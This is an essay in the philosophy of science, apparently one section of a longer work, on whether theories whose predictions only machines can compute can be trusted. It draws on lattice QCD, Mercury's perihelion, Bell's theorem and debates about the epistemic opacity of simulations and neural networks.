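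In quantum electrodynamics, each term of the series is far smaller than the one before, so a person can stop after one or two and still have a good prediction. This fails at the scale of a proton in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force that holds the proton together, because the force there is too strong for the terms to shrink. Wittig writes that the strong force's contribution to the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, largely cannot be calculated this way. The interpretation of quantum chromodynamics is no more settled than that of quantum mechanics.

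In 1974 Kenneth Wilson proposed replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points, called a lattice. A calculation of the proton's mass on a lattice goes roughly as follows.

1. Choose a grid, say 32 points along each of the three directions of space and 32 in time, which makes about a million points.
2. Describe the strong field by eight numbers on each link between neighbouring points. There are four links for every point, so one state of the field takes about 34 million numbers.
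3. The theory gives every possible state a weight, and its predictions are weighted averages over all the states. No computer can go through them all, so it draws a random sample in which the heavily weighted states turn up most often.
4. For each sampled state, calculate how fast a signal with the properties of a proton fades over time. The heavier the particle, the faster the fading. With grid points 0.1 femtometres apart (a femtometre is a millionth of a nanometre), the signal of a particle as heavy as the proton falls to about 62 percent of its value with each step.
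5. Read off the mass from the rate of fading, and repeat with finer and larger grids to estimate the error that the grid introduces.

In 2008 a European collaboration calculated the proton's mass in this way and got about 936 million electronvolts, with an uncertainty of three or four percent. The measured value is about 938. The calculation used a few other measured masses as inputs, but not the proton's. The masses of the quarks inside the proton add up to only about one percent of its mass, so nearly all of the calculated value comes from the computation.

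Nobody has derived the proton's mass by hand. Pen-and-paper approximations exist, but they are crude, and no person could average over states that each consist of 34 million numbers. If the historical premise means that people could derive by hand every prediction that scientists used, then the proton's mass, larger molecules and the five-loop coefficient are all counterexamples.

Physicists already had reason to trust quantum chromodynamics 35 years before it yielded an accurate mass for the proton. In 1973 David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer showed by hand that in this theory the strong force weakens at very short distances. That explained why quarks had behaved almost like free particles when experimenters fired electrons at protons.

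### Small cases and the overlap argument

A defender of the premise can grant that machines have gone far beyond what people can compute, but reply that people wrote the equations and the programs and could work small cases themselves. Many simulations began as small cases. Humphreys mentions that the first versions of Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation, in which people with mild preferences about their neighbours end up sharply divided, were "done 'by hand'".

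Aoyama's group used a program to analyse the diagrams and generate the code that evaluated its integrals. Volkov also used a program to generate his code. People wrote the rules these generators followed, which is about as close as anyone gets to writing all the code in a calculation of this size.

Small cases matter because of what Humphreys, in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, calls the overlap argument, which began as an argument about instruments. People can look at a distant tower through a telescope, then walk over to it and see that it matches what the telescope showed. This gives them some reason to trust the telescope when they point it at the moons of Jupiter, where they cannot walk. In computation, the overlap is the set of cases that both a person and a machine can work out. If the two agree there, people have some reason to trust the machine on cases that only it can work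 out.

Many computer calculations of the weather can be checked against work done by hand. The equation in the ENIAC forecasts has simple wave-like solutions that Carl-Gustaf Rossby had worked out on paper in 1939. Lynch's computer rerun of Richardson's forecast agreed with the original hand calculation in predicting a rise in pressure that never happened. Such agreement is evidence that the machine does what a person would do with the same equations and data, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is true.

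In calculations of the electron's magnetism, people can check less of the work themselves with each added loop. They can check a program by hand at one loop and, with great effort, at two. At three and four loops, they compare approximate computer results with exact ones, which other computers helped to find. At five loops, the comparison of the 389 pieces relied on results from the lower levels. Agreement at lower levels supports trust at a higher one only if the method works equally well there. The 98 biased integrals arise only at five loops, so checks at lower levels could not test them.

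The proton's mass has the least overlap between hand and computer calculation, because the hand calculations concern other quantities. Wilson showed on paper how quarks bind together on a very coarse grid, and the 1973 work gives the behaviour of the force at short distances. In 1980 Michael Creutz simulated a simpler relative of the theory and found that his results followed the hand calculation on coarse grids and shifted to the expected short-distance behaviour on finer ones. Nobody had a hand calculation for the range in between, where the proton's mass belongs.

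The premise that survives these cases is weaker than the original:

*In every past case in which scientists used an uninterpreted theory, some people could derive some of its predictions by hand, and people knew the rules by which machines derived the rest.*

This is a large concession. If scientists have reasonably relied on predictions of uninterpreted theories that nobody could derive by hand, then being able to derive a prediction by hand cannot be what makes it reasonable to rely on it. If hand computation matters, it must matter indirectly, by giving people small cases and a grasp of the rules, which they use to judge the rest. An advocate of machine-only theories can also point out that the part of the calculation people can do by hand has already shrunk from most of it in Schwinger's time to a few simplified cases in the lattice work, without any obvious disaster.

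Still, people have always been able to work out some cases of these theories by hand. A machine-only theory with no case simple enough for a person to work out would have no precedent in this history, not even in quantum chromodynamics. A theory whose simplest cases people could work out would be much closer to the lattice calculations, so the objection from hand computation would be weaker against it.

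### Whether people know what their programs do

The second half of the weakened premise, that people knew the rules, is less secure than it looks. Humphreys holds that computer simulations are essentially opaque because no person can examine and justify every step. Other philosophers disagree about whether this is true and, if so, who is responsible for the opacity.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) thinks the definition is unclear about what counts as a step. If the steps are large, such as the state of the climate in a given year, a scientist can know them quite well, because the program prints them out. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had tried to fix this by calling a simulation opaque when no one can check by hand that its result is correct. Their idea comes from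 a dispute about the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. Beisbart accepts that most simulations are opaque in this sense but thinks this definition leaves something out. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know *and understand* why it gives the results it does.

This fits the cases here better. A physicist can write the equation of quantum chromodynamics on one line and explain every step of the lattice method, yet have little idea why the proton's mass comes out near 938 MeV rather than 700. On the other hand, if opacity comes in degrees, simulations and machine-only theories may differ less than the word "essential" suggests.

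Newman (2016), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, thinks simulations become opaque because developers neglect good software practice, such as managing human error and writing programs that others can maintain, and not because of human limits. Each shortcut adds to what programmers call technical debt, the extra work needed later because someone skipped a step. If he is right, people can correct much of the opacity in science.

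The five-loop calculation gives him some support. Aoyama and colleagues could trace the disagreement to 98 integrals because both groups had divided the work into well-defined pieces and kept the data. They concluded that both groups had written their programs correctly, yet the results still disagreed despite this good practice. A program with only 30 independent yes-or-no choices has over a billion possible paths, so no programmer can try every one, however tidy the code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the same model can give different results in another programming language or on another machine, so someone who knows the equations may not know exactly what the computer does with them.

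Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, disagrees with both Humphreys and Newman. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from people's limits, whether those of human nature or of poor skill or practice. Training or better software would not remove it. Alvarado and John Symons had earlier complained, in *Can we trust Big Data?*, that the whole debate neglects how people find and correct errors in software. How people do this is the more useful question for the weakened premise, because Petermann, Lynch and Aoyama's group showed how well they knew their rules by tracking down errors.

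Astronomers who simulate black holes know the equations they are using but do not fully understand why a simulation succeeds or fails. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, by the philosophers Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder, examines simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The equations combine Einstein's theory of gravity with the physics of magnetised fluids, and physicists wrote them down long ago. Doboszewski and Elder nevertheless judge the simulations opaque in a sense they take from Eric Winsberg's work on climate models, meaning that modellers do not fully understand which features of a model account for its successes and failures.

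They argue that opaque methods such as machine learning could still help with the images, but that astronomers should trust them only where other methods provide independent checks. The telescope team's present way of turning radio signals into images does not depend on the troubled simulations of Sagittarius A*. A learning system trained on those simulations would inherit their faults, and examining the system itself would not reveal them.

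## What hand computation gave people who could not interpret a theory

Physicists trust the calculated mass of the proton although nobody has derived it by hand. So if the relevance premise is true, hand computation must have helped justify using uninterpreted theories in some way other than by confirming every prediction. One way to test this is to look at what people used hand computation for. They caught each other's mistakes, found out why predictions had failed, guessed at answers before calculating, extended theories to new areas and trained successors. In one case, they also turned a dispute about interpretation into an experiment.

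### Catching each other's mistakes

In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford found a small difference between two energy levels of hydrogen that are exactly equal according to Dirac's equation. Explaining the difference was an early test for quantum electrodynamics. Feynman and Schwinger each calculated it and got the same value, but Bruce French, a student at MIT, and his supervisor Victor Weisskopf got a value that differed by about 2 percent. Weisskopf doubted that the two best calculators in the field could both be wrong, so he held the paper back.

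They were both wrong. The calculation has one part for low-energy photons and another for high-energy ones, and French found that Feynman had joined the parts incorrectly, with a 1 where there should have been 5/6. In 1949 Feynman apologized in print for the delay he had caused, in footnote 13, which he called appropriately numbered.

Two independent results had agreed on the wrong answer, so agreement alone was poor evidence. French settled the matter by going through Feynman's steps and pointing to the wrong one. He could do this without any view about what the world is like if the theory is true.

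People went on doing this after computers took over most of the work. In 2001 an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the magnetism of the muon 2.6 standard deviations from its predicted value, and some physicists hoped this was a sign of unknown particles. Marc Knecht and Andreas Nyffeler then reworked one small contribution to the prediction, using formulas for most of the integration, and found that two groups had published it with the wrong sign. One of the groups, Masashi Hayakawa and Toichiro Kinoshita, traced its mistake to a misread convention in a computer algebra program. With the sign corrected, the discrepancy fell to about 1.6 standard deviations.

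### Uranus and Mercury

By the 1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree, from where Newton's law predicted. The fault could have been in the observations, the arithmetic, the list of planets or the law itself. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris first recalculated the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn on Uranus and found mistakes in the existing tables, but correcting them did not remove the discrepancy. He then assumed that an unknown planet was responsible and worked backwards from the remaining discrepancy to its position. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle searched for it from Berlin and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. John Couch Adams had done a similar calculation in England.

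Le Verrier put his predicted planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Neptune is about 30 times as far, but the orbit he calculated happened to give nearly the right direction for it in the 1840s.

In 1859 Le Verrier announced a similar problem with Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 575 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). On modern figures, Venus causes about 278 of these, Jupiter 154, the Earth 90 and the other planets 10, which leaves 43 unexplained. Le Verrier's own figure for the unexplained part was 38. He considered whether Venus might be a tenth heavier than assumed, but it would then have disturbed the Earth's orbit more than astronomers observed. So he proposed unseen matter between Mercury and the Sun, and observers spent decades looking for a planet they called Vulcan.

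This time the law was at fault. In November 1915 Einstein worked out from general relativity, his new theory of gravity, that a planet's closest point should advance on every orbit by an extra angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres for the Sun, *a* is the planet's average distance from the Sun and *e* measures how elongated its orbit is. For Mercury *a* is 57.9 million kilometres and 1 − e² is 0.958. The formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes 415 orbits per century, which makes 43.

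Hand computation gave Le Verrier an itemized account of Mercury's motion. He could say how much of it each planet caused, rule out a heavier Venus, and give his successors a definite number that any better theory had to produce. But he could not tell from the computation which explanation was right. He reasoned about Mercury in much the same way as he had about Uranus, but this time he was wrong, and the mistake lasted for 56 years.

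A predictor that learns from data may not give such an itemized account. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of orbits using Newton's law and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, to predict them. It predicted future positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to give the forces on the planets, the forces it gave made no sense, and the law they implied changed with the subset of data the researchers examined. If such a model mispredicted Uranus's position, nobody could use it to work out how much of the error came from Saturn. The experiment shows that accurate prediction can come without an itemized account, but it tested one model that learned only from orbits, so it doesn't show that this is always the case.

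### Seeing roughly what follows

Physicists usually have some idea of what an answer should look like before they calculate it exactly, and they distrust a result that looks quite different. In 2005, the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks based an account of scientific understanding on this ability to anticipate results. Their criterion, in de Regt's later wording, is that a theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations".

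"Characteristic" consequences are those typical of the theory. The criterion refers to context because intelligibility depends on the people as well as the theory, which may be opaque to a beginner and intelligible to an expert. The theory needs to be intelligible in only one of its representations, so a physicist who struggles with the matrix form of quantum mechanics may still understand the wave form. De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scientific understanding across disciplines* that the criterion suits quantitative theories best and is sufficient but not necessary, so a theory that fails it might be intelligible in some other way.

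De Regt's example, also used in Kitajima's *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025), comes from Ludwig Boltzmann's work on gases. Suppose a gas consists of molecules flying about in a closed container.

1. Pressure on the walls comes from molecules hitting them, so it depends on how hard and how often they hit.
2. Heating the gas makes the molecules move faster.
3. Faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.
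4. So the pressure goes up.

This conclusion is right and typical of the theory, and reaching it takes no calculation. An exact calculation also gives the size of the increase. Between 20 and 40 degrees Celsius, the average speed rises by 3.4 percent, so the molecules hit the walls 3.4 percent harder and 3.4 percent more often, and the pressure rises by 6.8 percent. The University of Oxford's *Atoms, Molecules and Moles* uses the same picture to explain Boyle's law, under which halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, because each cubic centimetre then contains twice as many molecules.

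People can also reason this way about quantum mechanics, even though it lacks the gas theory's clear picture of what it describes. In hydrogen, halving the electron's distance from the nucleus doubles the amount by which the attraction lowers its energy, but quadruples its energy of motion. At small enough distances the energy of motion always outweighs the attraction, so the atom settles at a finite size instead of collapsing. A physicist can see this without solving Schrödinger's equation or having any opinion about what ψ is. Heisenberg took a similar view of understanding in 1927. According to a passage quoted in *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024), he thought we understand a theory when we can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and have checked that it never contradicts itself.

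A theory can therefore be intelligible without an agreed interpretation, so the criterion is useful to both sides here. But the theory does need a minimal interpretation. In *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?*, De Haro and de Regt (2018) call a theory that is only a set of equations a bare theory, and hold that it makes no predictions because nothing connects its symbols with physical things. In Schrödinger's calculation of hydrogen, the assumptions about energy and light made that connection.

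Whether this ability depends on hand computation is less clear. De Haro and de Regt call the skills involved tacit knowledge, which scientists learn through education and practice and which rules cannot replace. Most physicists have practiced largely by working problems on paper. But de Regt and colleagues also describe astrophysicists who get a feel for a simulation by picturing how the simulated star or galaxy develops. In one example, researchers simulated a star falling apart near a massive black hole. A bubble of gas formed around the wreck, with a surface at the right temperature to give off visible and ultraviolet light, which explained a puzzling signal. Nobody could have derived that by hand, but someone who followed the simulation could say why the light was there. Although the astrophysicists knew the physics that had gone into the simulation, practice with a machine seems able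 to teach some of the skills that people used to learn on paper.

### New problems and new people

Heisenberg's matrix mechanics was correct, but at first few physicists could do much with it. De Haro and de Regt recount that physicists outside a small circle largely ignored it, partly because it offered no picture of the atom and partly because its mathematics was so difficult that even hydrogen was very hard to treat. Schrödinger's wave mechanics suited the skills most physicists already had, and they soon applied it to problems they could not solve before.

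One of these was radioactivity. Some heavy nuclei emit alpha particles, at rates that vary enormously. Polonium-212 releases about twice as much energy per decay as uranium-238, but it decays about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> times as fast, with a half-life of 0.3 microseconds instead of 4.5 billion years. In 1928 George Gamow, and independently Ronald Gurney and Edward Condon, explained why. The particle does not have enough energy to get over the barrier around the nucleus. In Schrödinger's equation, however, ψ dies away inside the barrier, roughly as it does with distance in hydrogen, and a little is left on the far side, so the particle occasionally gets out. Because ψ dies away exponentially, a modest change in the height or width of the barrier changes the rate by a huge factor. Schrödinger had not designed the equation for nuclei, but Gamow could apply it to them because he knew how its solutions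 behave.

Feynman's diagrams did something similar for quantum electrodynamics. Schwinger's version of the theory was abstract and very hard to use, and the diagrams, which Feynman introduced in 1948, made the calculations far simpler. De Haro and de Regt note that physicists were at first confused about how to use them and had to learn the method through apprenticeship. Freeman Dyson, who had spent time with Feynman, explained how the diagrams followed from the theory and taught them to young physicists in Princeton, and within a few years the diagrams were standard.

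Teaching alone hardly seems to justify using a theory, since people also teach astrology. Teaching is valuable because it preserves the other abilities. If Feynman had been the only person who could do his calculations, French could not have corrected them. A community that uses a machine-only theory could still train newcomers, but only to get answers out of the machine.

### Bell's theorem

For decades, no experiment seemed able to bear on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Einstein suspected that particles carry properties, called hidden variables, that fix the results of measurements in advance, but most of his colleagues thought the question was pointless. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that reproduced the predictions of quantum mechanics. John Bell noticed that it did so only by letting a measurement in one place instantly affect a distant particle. In 1964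 he proved in a few pages that any hidden-variable theory that reproduces those predictions must do the same. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt put the result into the CHSH form, which suits experiments better.

Suppose a source sends out photons in pairs, one to Alice and one to Bob, who are far apart. Alice sets her polarizing filter in one of two directions, *a* or *a′*, and Bob sets his at *b* or *b′*. Each records +1 if the photon gets through and −1 if it does not. They multiply their two results, so the product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. E(a,b) is the average product over many pairs when the settings are *a* and *b*. The quantity that matters is

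S = E(a,b) − E(a,b′) + E(a′,b) + E(a′,b′)

Suppose first that each pair carries instructions that fix what each photon will do at either setting, and that neither side's choice affects the other side. Write A and A′ for Alice's two possible results and B and B′ for Bob's. For a single pair the sum is

A × (B − B′) + A′ × (B + B′)

If B and B′ are equal, the first bracket is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first is +2 or −2 and the second is 0. Since A and A′ are each +1 or −1, the total is always +2 or −2, so its average over many pairs lies between −2 and +2. S therefore cannot be more than 2, whatever the instructions. Letting the photons behave partly at random does not raise this limit, because it only mixes different sets of instructions.

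Quantum mechanics allows pairs of photons to share a state, called entangled, in which their results match whenever the two filters point the same way. When the filters are at an angle θ, the results match with probability cos²θ, the same rule that governs a polarized photon meeting a single filter. They differ with probability sin²θ, so the average product is cos²θ − sin²θ. The calculation for the best choice of directions follows.

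| Alice's filter | Bob's filter | Angle between them | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0° | *b* = 22.5° | 22.5° | +0.707 |
| *a* = 0° | *b′* = 67.5° | 67.5° | −0.707 |
| *a′* = 45° | *b* = 22.5° | 22.5° | +0.707 |
| *a′* = 45° | *b′* = 67.5° | 22.5° | +0.707 |

The second average enters S with a minus sign, so all four contributions add together. S is 4 × 0.707, or 2√2 (about 2.83). Boris Tsirelson later proved that quantum mechanics cannot give a larger value.

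In 1982 Alain Aspect's group near Paris measured 2.70, with an uncertainty of about 0.015. Kitajima describes how later experimenters tightened the test by choosing the settings with fast random number generators, and then with light from quasars billions of light years away, so that nothing nearby could have arranged the settings in advance. The results rule out every theory in which the photons carry local instructions and the choice of settings is independent of those instructions. They do not rule out Bohm's theory, which gives up locality, or superdeterminism, in which the past fixes both the photons and the settings. The experiments partly answered a question that most physicists had regarded as philosophy.

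Bell needed to know the formalism well to see what was peculiar about one hidden-variable theory. He then had to find an experimental setup, which nobody had built, where quantum mechanics and a whole family of rival theories would give different numbers. Anyone with a machine-only theory could get the 2.83 by entering the right four settings, but finding those settings was most of the achievement.

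But physicists had reasonably been using quantum mechanics for almost forty years when Bell's theorem appeared in 1964, so the theorem cannot be what justified them. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of Gamow's work on nuclei. People gained these results from a theory they could compute with, and losing them would matter, but they are not reasons to believe the theory's predictions. If the relevance premise is right, it is mostly because of the work of people like French and Le Verrier, who were finding out whether predictions were correct and why.

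### If only predictions matter

Instrumentalists hold that a scientific theory is only a tool for predicting observations. The physicist Steven Weinberg once wrote that the important thing in general relativity is to predict things like the images on astronomers' photographic plates, and that it makes no difference whether people attribute them to a force or to curved space and time. On this view, hand computation was valuable because it produced predictions when nothing else could.

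The cases above give the instrumentalist considerable support. Telescope observations showed that something was wrong with the predicted motions of Uranus and Mercury, and a new measurement led Petermann to recheck Karplus and Kroll's faulty coefficient. Observation could check a machine's predictions equally well. Empiricist philosophers have a more general argument, which *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises against de Regt's 2017 book. They can argue that explanations are valuable only as a means to theories that fit what people observe, and that any further value is psychological or practical.

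The Transmitter's essay infers that the public funds science for reasons other than the beauty of understanding, since the American National Endowment for the Arts gets around $200 million a year and the country's two main science agencies get more than $50 billion. If AI systems deliver predictions that lead to drugs and to treatments for seizures, the public will probably not mind that nobody understands them.

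This is persuasive as far as it goes, but people rely on predictions that nobody has tested yet, so instrumentalists have to care about those. A good record supports a new prediction only if the new case resembles the old ones, and knowing how a prediction arises helps people judge the resemblance. Newton's law had an excellent record when it failed for Mercury. Einstein's formula shows why it failed there first, because the extra angle grows as the orbit gets smaller, and for the Earth it is under 4 arcseconds per century. With a line of algebra, anyone can work out for which orbits Newton's law is still good enough. So hand computation can matter even to someone who wants only correct predictions from a theory. For that person, though, it is one kind of evidence about reliability among others, and enough testing under varied enough conditions might replace it.

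### Deutsch's oracle

The physicist David Deutsch thinks instrumentalism is wrong about what theories are for. In *The Theory of Everything*, he imagines an oracle that correctly predicts the result of any possible experiment but explains nothing. If instrumentalists are right, we would have no further use for theories once we had this oracle.

Deutsch asks how we would build a spaceship with the oracle. If we gave it a design and a plan for a test flight, it could predict the outcome, but it could not produce the design. If it predicted that the ship would explode on takeoff, it could not show us how to prevent that. We would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work before we could improve it. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments, not theories. He adds that we already have something like it in the physical world, which gives us the result of any experiment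 we manage to perform.

The thought experiment shows that people use theories to decide what to try, and that they would still have to decide this even with perfect predictions. In Bell's case, deciding what to try was the hard part. The thought experiment also shows how generous the instrumentalist's picture is, since the oracle never errs and real predictors do. Deutsch makes this point about weather forecasts. He cares whether a forecast of wind comes from a nearby area of high pressure or a distant hurricane, because he would take more precautions against the hurricane.

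Deutsch's argument supports the objection from hand computation less than it seems to, because he is defending explanation rather than hand computation. He says that someone who memorizes a formula for the positions of the planets understands their motions no better than someone who memorizes the positions. By that standard, a physicist of 1930 who could calculate the energy of helium but had no account of what ψ was had only a slow and limited oracle, a source of predictions without explanations. Deutsch would not consider that physicist's position satisfactory. He is a leading defender of the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome happens, and he thinks quantum mechanics has had a good explanation for a long time.

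The spaceship argument also assumes that people have to come up with the designs. Suppose instead that a computer generates designs and keeps those the oracle predicts will fly, which seems to require no understanding. The computer would need guidance about which designs are promising, because a design with only 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10<sup>30</sup> versions, and checking them all at a billion per second would take some 40 trillion years. But an AI system might have learned to provide that guidance in a form no person could state. Deutsch's argument would then establish that building spaceships takes more than an oracle, but leave open whether people must provide the rest.

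### Standards that have changed before

Physics has also given up three requirements for understanding that once seemed essential. Critics of Newton insisted that one body can move another only by touching it. In 1884 Lord Kelvin told an audience in Baltimore that the test of understanding something in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it. Schrödinger said of description in space and time that "what we cannot comprehend within it we cannot understand at all". De Regt concludes in *Space-time Visualisation and the Intelligibility of Physical Theories* that picturing a theory in space and time is useful but not necessary for making it intelligible. His book draws similar conclusions about several other supposed requirements.

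This seems to count against the relevance premise. Wanting to work things out on paper may be another habit that people have mistaken for a requirement. Scientists who grow up with AI systems may find theories only machines can use no stranger than their grandparents found quantum mechanics, and may think it quaint to want to check the integrals by hand.

The history of those changes suggests otherwise, since in each case people learned to work with the new theory while the old demand was weakening. Newton's contemporaries Huygens and Leibniz rejected attraction across empty space. Two generations later, Clairaut and his colleagues still had no cause for it, but they were using it to predict the return of a comet, and the objection had lost most of its force. Matrix mechanics did not persuade physicists to stop asking for a picture of the atom. Most of them ignored it until they had wave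 mechanics, a version they could use. By the time it became clear that ψ did not give them a picture either, because it was not a wave in ordinary space, they were solving problems with it every day. Feynman's diagrams confused people until they had practised with them.

Competence may not have been the cause in every case, and acceptance and skill probably reinforced each other. The evidence is also limited to a few episodes from physics, most of which de Regt chose to illustrate his theory. His theory nearly guarantees the result, because it defines intelligibility in terms of scientists' skill in using a theory.

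On de Regt's account, skill with the theory has to come first, but people don't have to get it by calculating on paper. Before the 1940s there was hardly any other way to get it. The example of the astrophysicists and their simulated stars suggests that there may now be others. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence (2022)* already proposes using de Regt and Dieks's criterion to test whether scientists have grasped a new idea that came from a machine, by looking at what they can do with it. If people could learn to tell roughly what a machine's theory implies without asking the machine, standards might well change to accommodate the theory, even if nobody could derive an exact prediction. If they could not, the old examples would be of little help, because in none of them did scientists come to accept a theory that nobody had any skill in using.

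## What it means that only a machine can run, check or apply a theory

In 1926 a physicist could calculate the red line of hydrogen, look for it in a spectroscope, and judge whether the same equation would work for helium. Those are the abilities to run, check and apply a theory. People could lose one and keep the others, and the strength of the objection from hand computation depends on which they lose.

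### How the abilities come apart

Einstein derived gravitational waves from general relativity in 1916, but nobody had any evidence of them until the 1970s. Until then, people could run that part of the theory but not check it. By contrast, nobody could work through the calculations of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but a laboratory that can crystallize the protein can check the predicted shape.

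Applying a theory takes more than getting correct answers from it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and astronomers could compute with his rules and compare the results with the sky. But the rules do not include force or mass, so unlike Newton's law of gravitation, they could not predict that Jupiter pulls Saturn off its ellipse or how an apple falls.

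People can also keep a weaker ability to check a theory. Boge and Grünke's *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* describes neural networks that sort particle collisions into those that produced a hypothetical heavy particle and those that left the same debris without producing it. Nobody can tell which kind a single real collision was, so in 2014 physicists trained such networks on 2.6 million simulated collisions and tested them on 500,000 more, for which they knew the answers because they had set them in the simulation. The test therefore depends on how accurate the simulation is.

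Once people can't run a theory themselves, the third premise of the objection is true of it, even if they can still check and apply it. But they are much better off than people who can't check or apply it either, as would be the case with a machine-only theory in the full sense.

### Oracles, unusable laws and concepts nobody can grasp

*A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses "oracle" for a program that predicts accurately without showing how its inputs are linked to its outputs. Its leading example is AlphaFold 2. An oracle in this sense states no laws that people could read.

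An AI system might instead write down laws that people could read but not compute with. Quantum chromodynamics is already close to this. Its equation fits on one line, but only a few simplified cases can be solved by hand. If an AI system proposed an equation for superconductors and every solution needed a supercomputer, people could still ask whether the equation conserves energy or conflicts with relativity. Kaiser and colleagues would not mind if the program that produced the equation were opaque, since scientists don't have to submit measurements of their brain activity with their theories.

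The hardest case is a theory whose concepts humans cannot grasp. Kaiser and colleagues hold that people accept a new concept only when they can connect it to concepts they already have, as Einstein built space-time out of space and time. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Humphreys took seriously the possibility that networks represent aspects of nature "to which humans are not accustomed, and perhaps not even able to interpret". People could still check such a theory if it predicted temperatures or dates. They would lose that ability only if it predicted quantities nobody could identify.

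### Is a neural network only arithmetic?

Stöckler replied that people could in principle work through simulations without computers. The same reply applies to neural networks, and it fits Frigg and Reiss's view that simulation raises few new philosophical problems. The reply has some merit, because whether a result follows from its starting assumptions does not depend on who or what does the calculation. For example, 17 × 24 is 408 whether a child or a calculator works it out.

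Suppose one prediction takes 10<sup>12</sup> operations, roughly what a language model with a few hundred billion parameters needs to produce one word. At one operation every ten seconds, a person would need 10<sup>13</sup> seconds, or about 317,000 years. A thousand people sharing the work perfectly would need 317 years, and a million would need about four months. If each person made one mistake in every 10,000 operations, the calculation would contain a hundred million mistakes.

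Humphreys thinks that what matters for science is what people can do in practice. To say that a person could run the network "in principle", we have to ignore how long people live, how many workers are available and the mistakes they make, and if we ignore all that, hardly any calculation is impossible. The limit of what people can do in practice isn't sharp or fixed either, and the comet calculation was only just within it in 1757, but 317,000 years of calculation is far beyond it.

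Still, the arithmetic itself need not worry anyone, because a person can check a sample of it. If the machine records its intermediate results, a person can pick 1,000 of the 10<sup>12</sup> operations at random and redo them in under three hours. If one percent of the operations were wrong, the chance that the sample contained no errors would be about 1 in 23,000.

### Doing the sums and deriving the prediction

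Doing a network's sums is different from deriving a prediction. Someone who worked through Schrödinger's calculation and got the wrong wavelength for hydrogen could ask whether the electron's potential energy really varies as 1/r, or whether the light carries off the energy difference between two levels. Both are claims about the world that might be false. The numbers inside a network usually don't correspond to any particular claim.

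Boge and Grünke explain networks with a small task. There are two inputs, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and the network should give 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One network that does this computes

max(0, x + y) − 2 × max(0, x + y − 1)

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the bracket. Inputs of 1 and 0 give 1 − 0 = 1, and inputs of 1 and 1 give 2 − 2 = 0. Another network computes

max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

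and gives the same answers in all four cases. The formula with the sums counts the inputs and penalizes a count of two, while the formula with the differences looks for a mismatch. If both inputs are 1/2, a case outside the original task, the counting network gives 1 and the mismatch network gives 0. So two networks with identical records can disagree about a new case. With networks this small, people can see why and decide which one they want.

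They cannot do this with the networks that sorted collisions, although those are small by present standards. The deep ones had five layers of 300 units each between the input and the output. Moving from each of these layers to the next takes 300 × 300 multiplications, which makes 360,000 for the four steps. At ten seconds each, fifty people could do them in 20 hours, or half a working week. But a signal can take about 2.4 trillion paths through those layers, and Boge and Grünke doubt that any simple procedure could let a person follow it. If the network classified a collision wrongly, the fifty people could confirm that they had multiplied correctly, but they would have no assumption to go back and question.

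By the standard that the historical premise requires, the fifty people have run the network's arithmetic without deriving its prediction.

The line is not perfectly sharp. Simulations of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, include functions that physicists simply fitted to measurements. A network also rests on assumptions that people can question, above all that new cases will resemble the training data. But this assumption is about the network as a whole, so doubting it doesn't show anyone which of the network's numbers to correct.

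### Levels of opacity

Boge and Grünke (2019) add a third level to Humphreys's opacity and essential opacity. A process is *fundamentally* opaque if no agent of any nature could know everything relevant about it.

Boge and Grünke test for fundamental opacity with the demon that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, an intellect that reasons as people do but with vastly more power. The demon could work through every step of a simulation, or of a network and its training, so neither is fundamentally opaque. It could also complete the 317,000-year calculation. Their candidate for fundamental opacity is the exact velocity of a particle in Bohm's theory, which has a definite value that no experiment can reveal. They add that executing an algorithm is not the same as understanding it, even for the demon, though inspecting every step would give it an excellent start.

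Their formal version of essential opacity seems too weak because it replaces Humphreys's "cannot know" with "does not know at any time". On that definition, a cosine table is essentially opaque to a student who uses it all her life and never learns how to calculate a cosine, even though she could have learned the method in an afternoon.

Their account of where opacity comes from is more useful here. Simulations are opaque because they are complicated. The software that simulates collisions for ATLAS, a large particle detector, uses around a million lines of code in several languages. But physicists wrote the parts from models they understood, and they test the parts separately and together, so teamwork can remove much of the opacity. A neural network is also opaque because of how it is trained. An algorithm adjusts its numbers over thousands of rounds without anyone choosing them, and nobody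 can reconstruct those rounds from the finished network.

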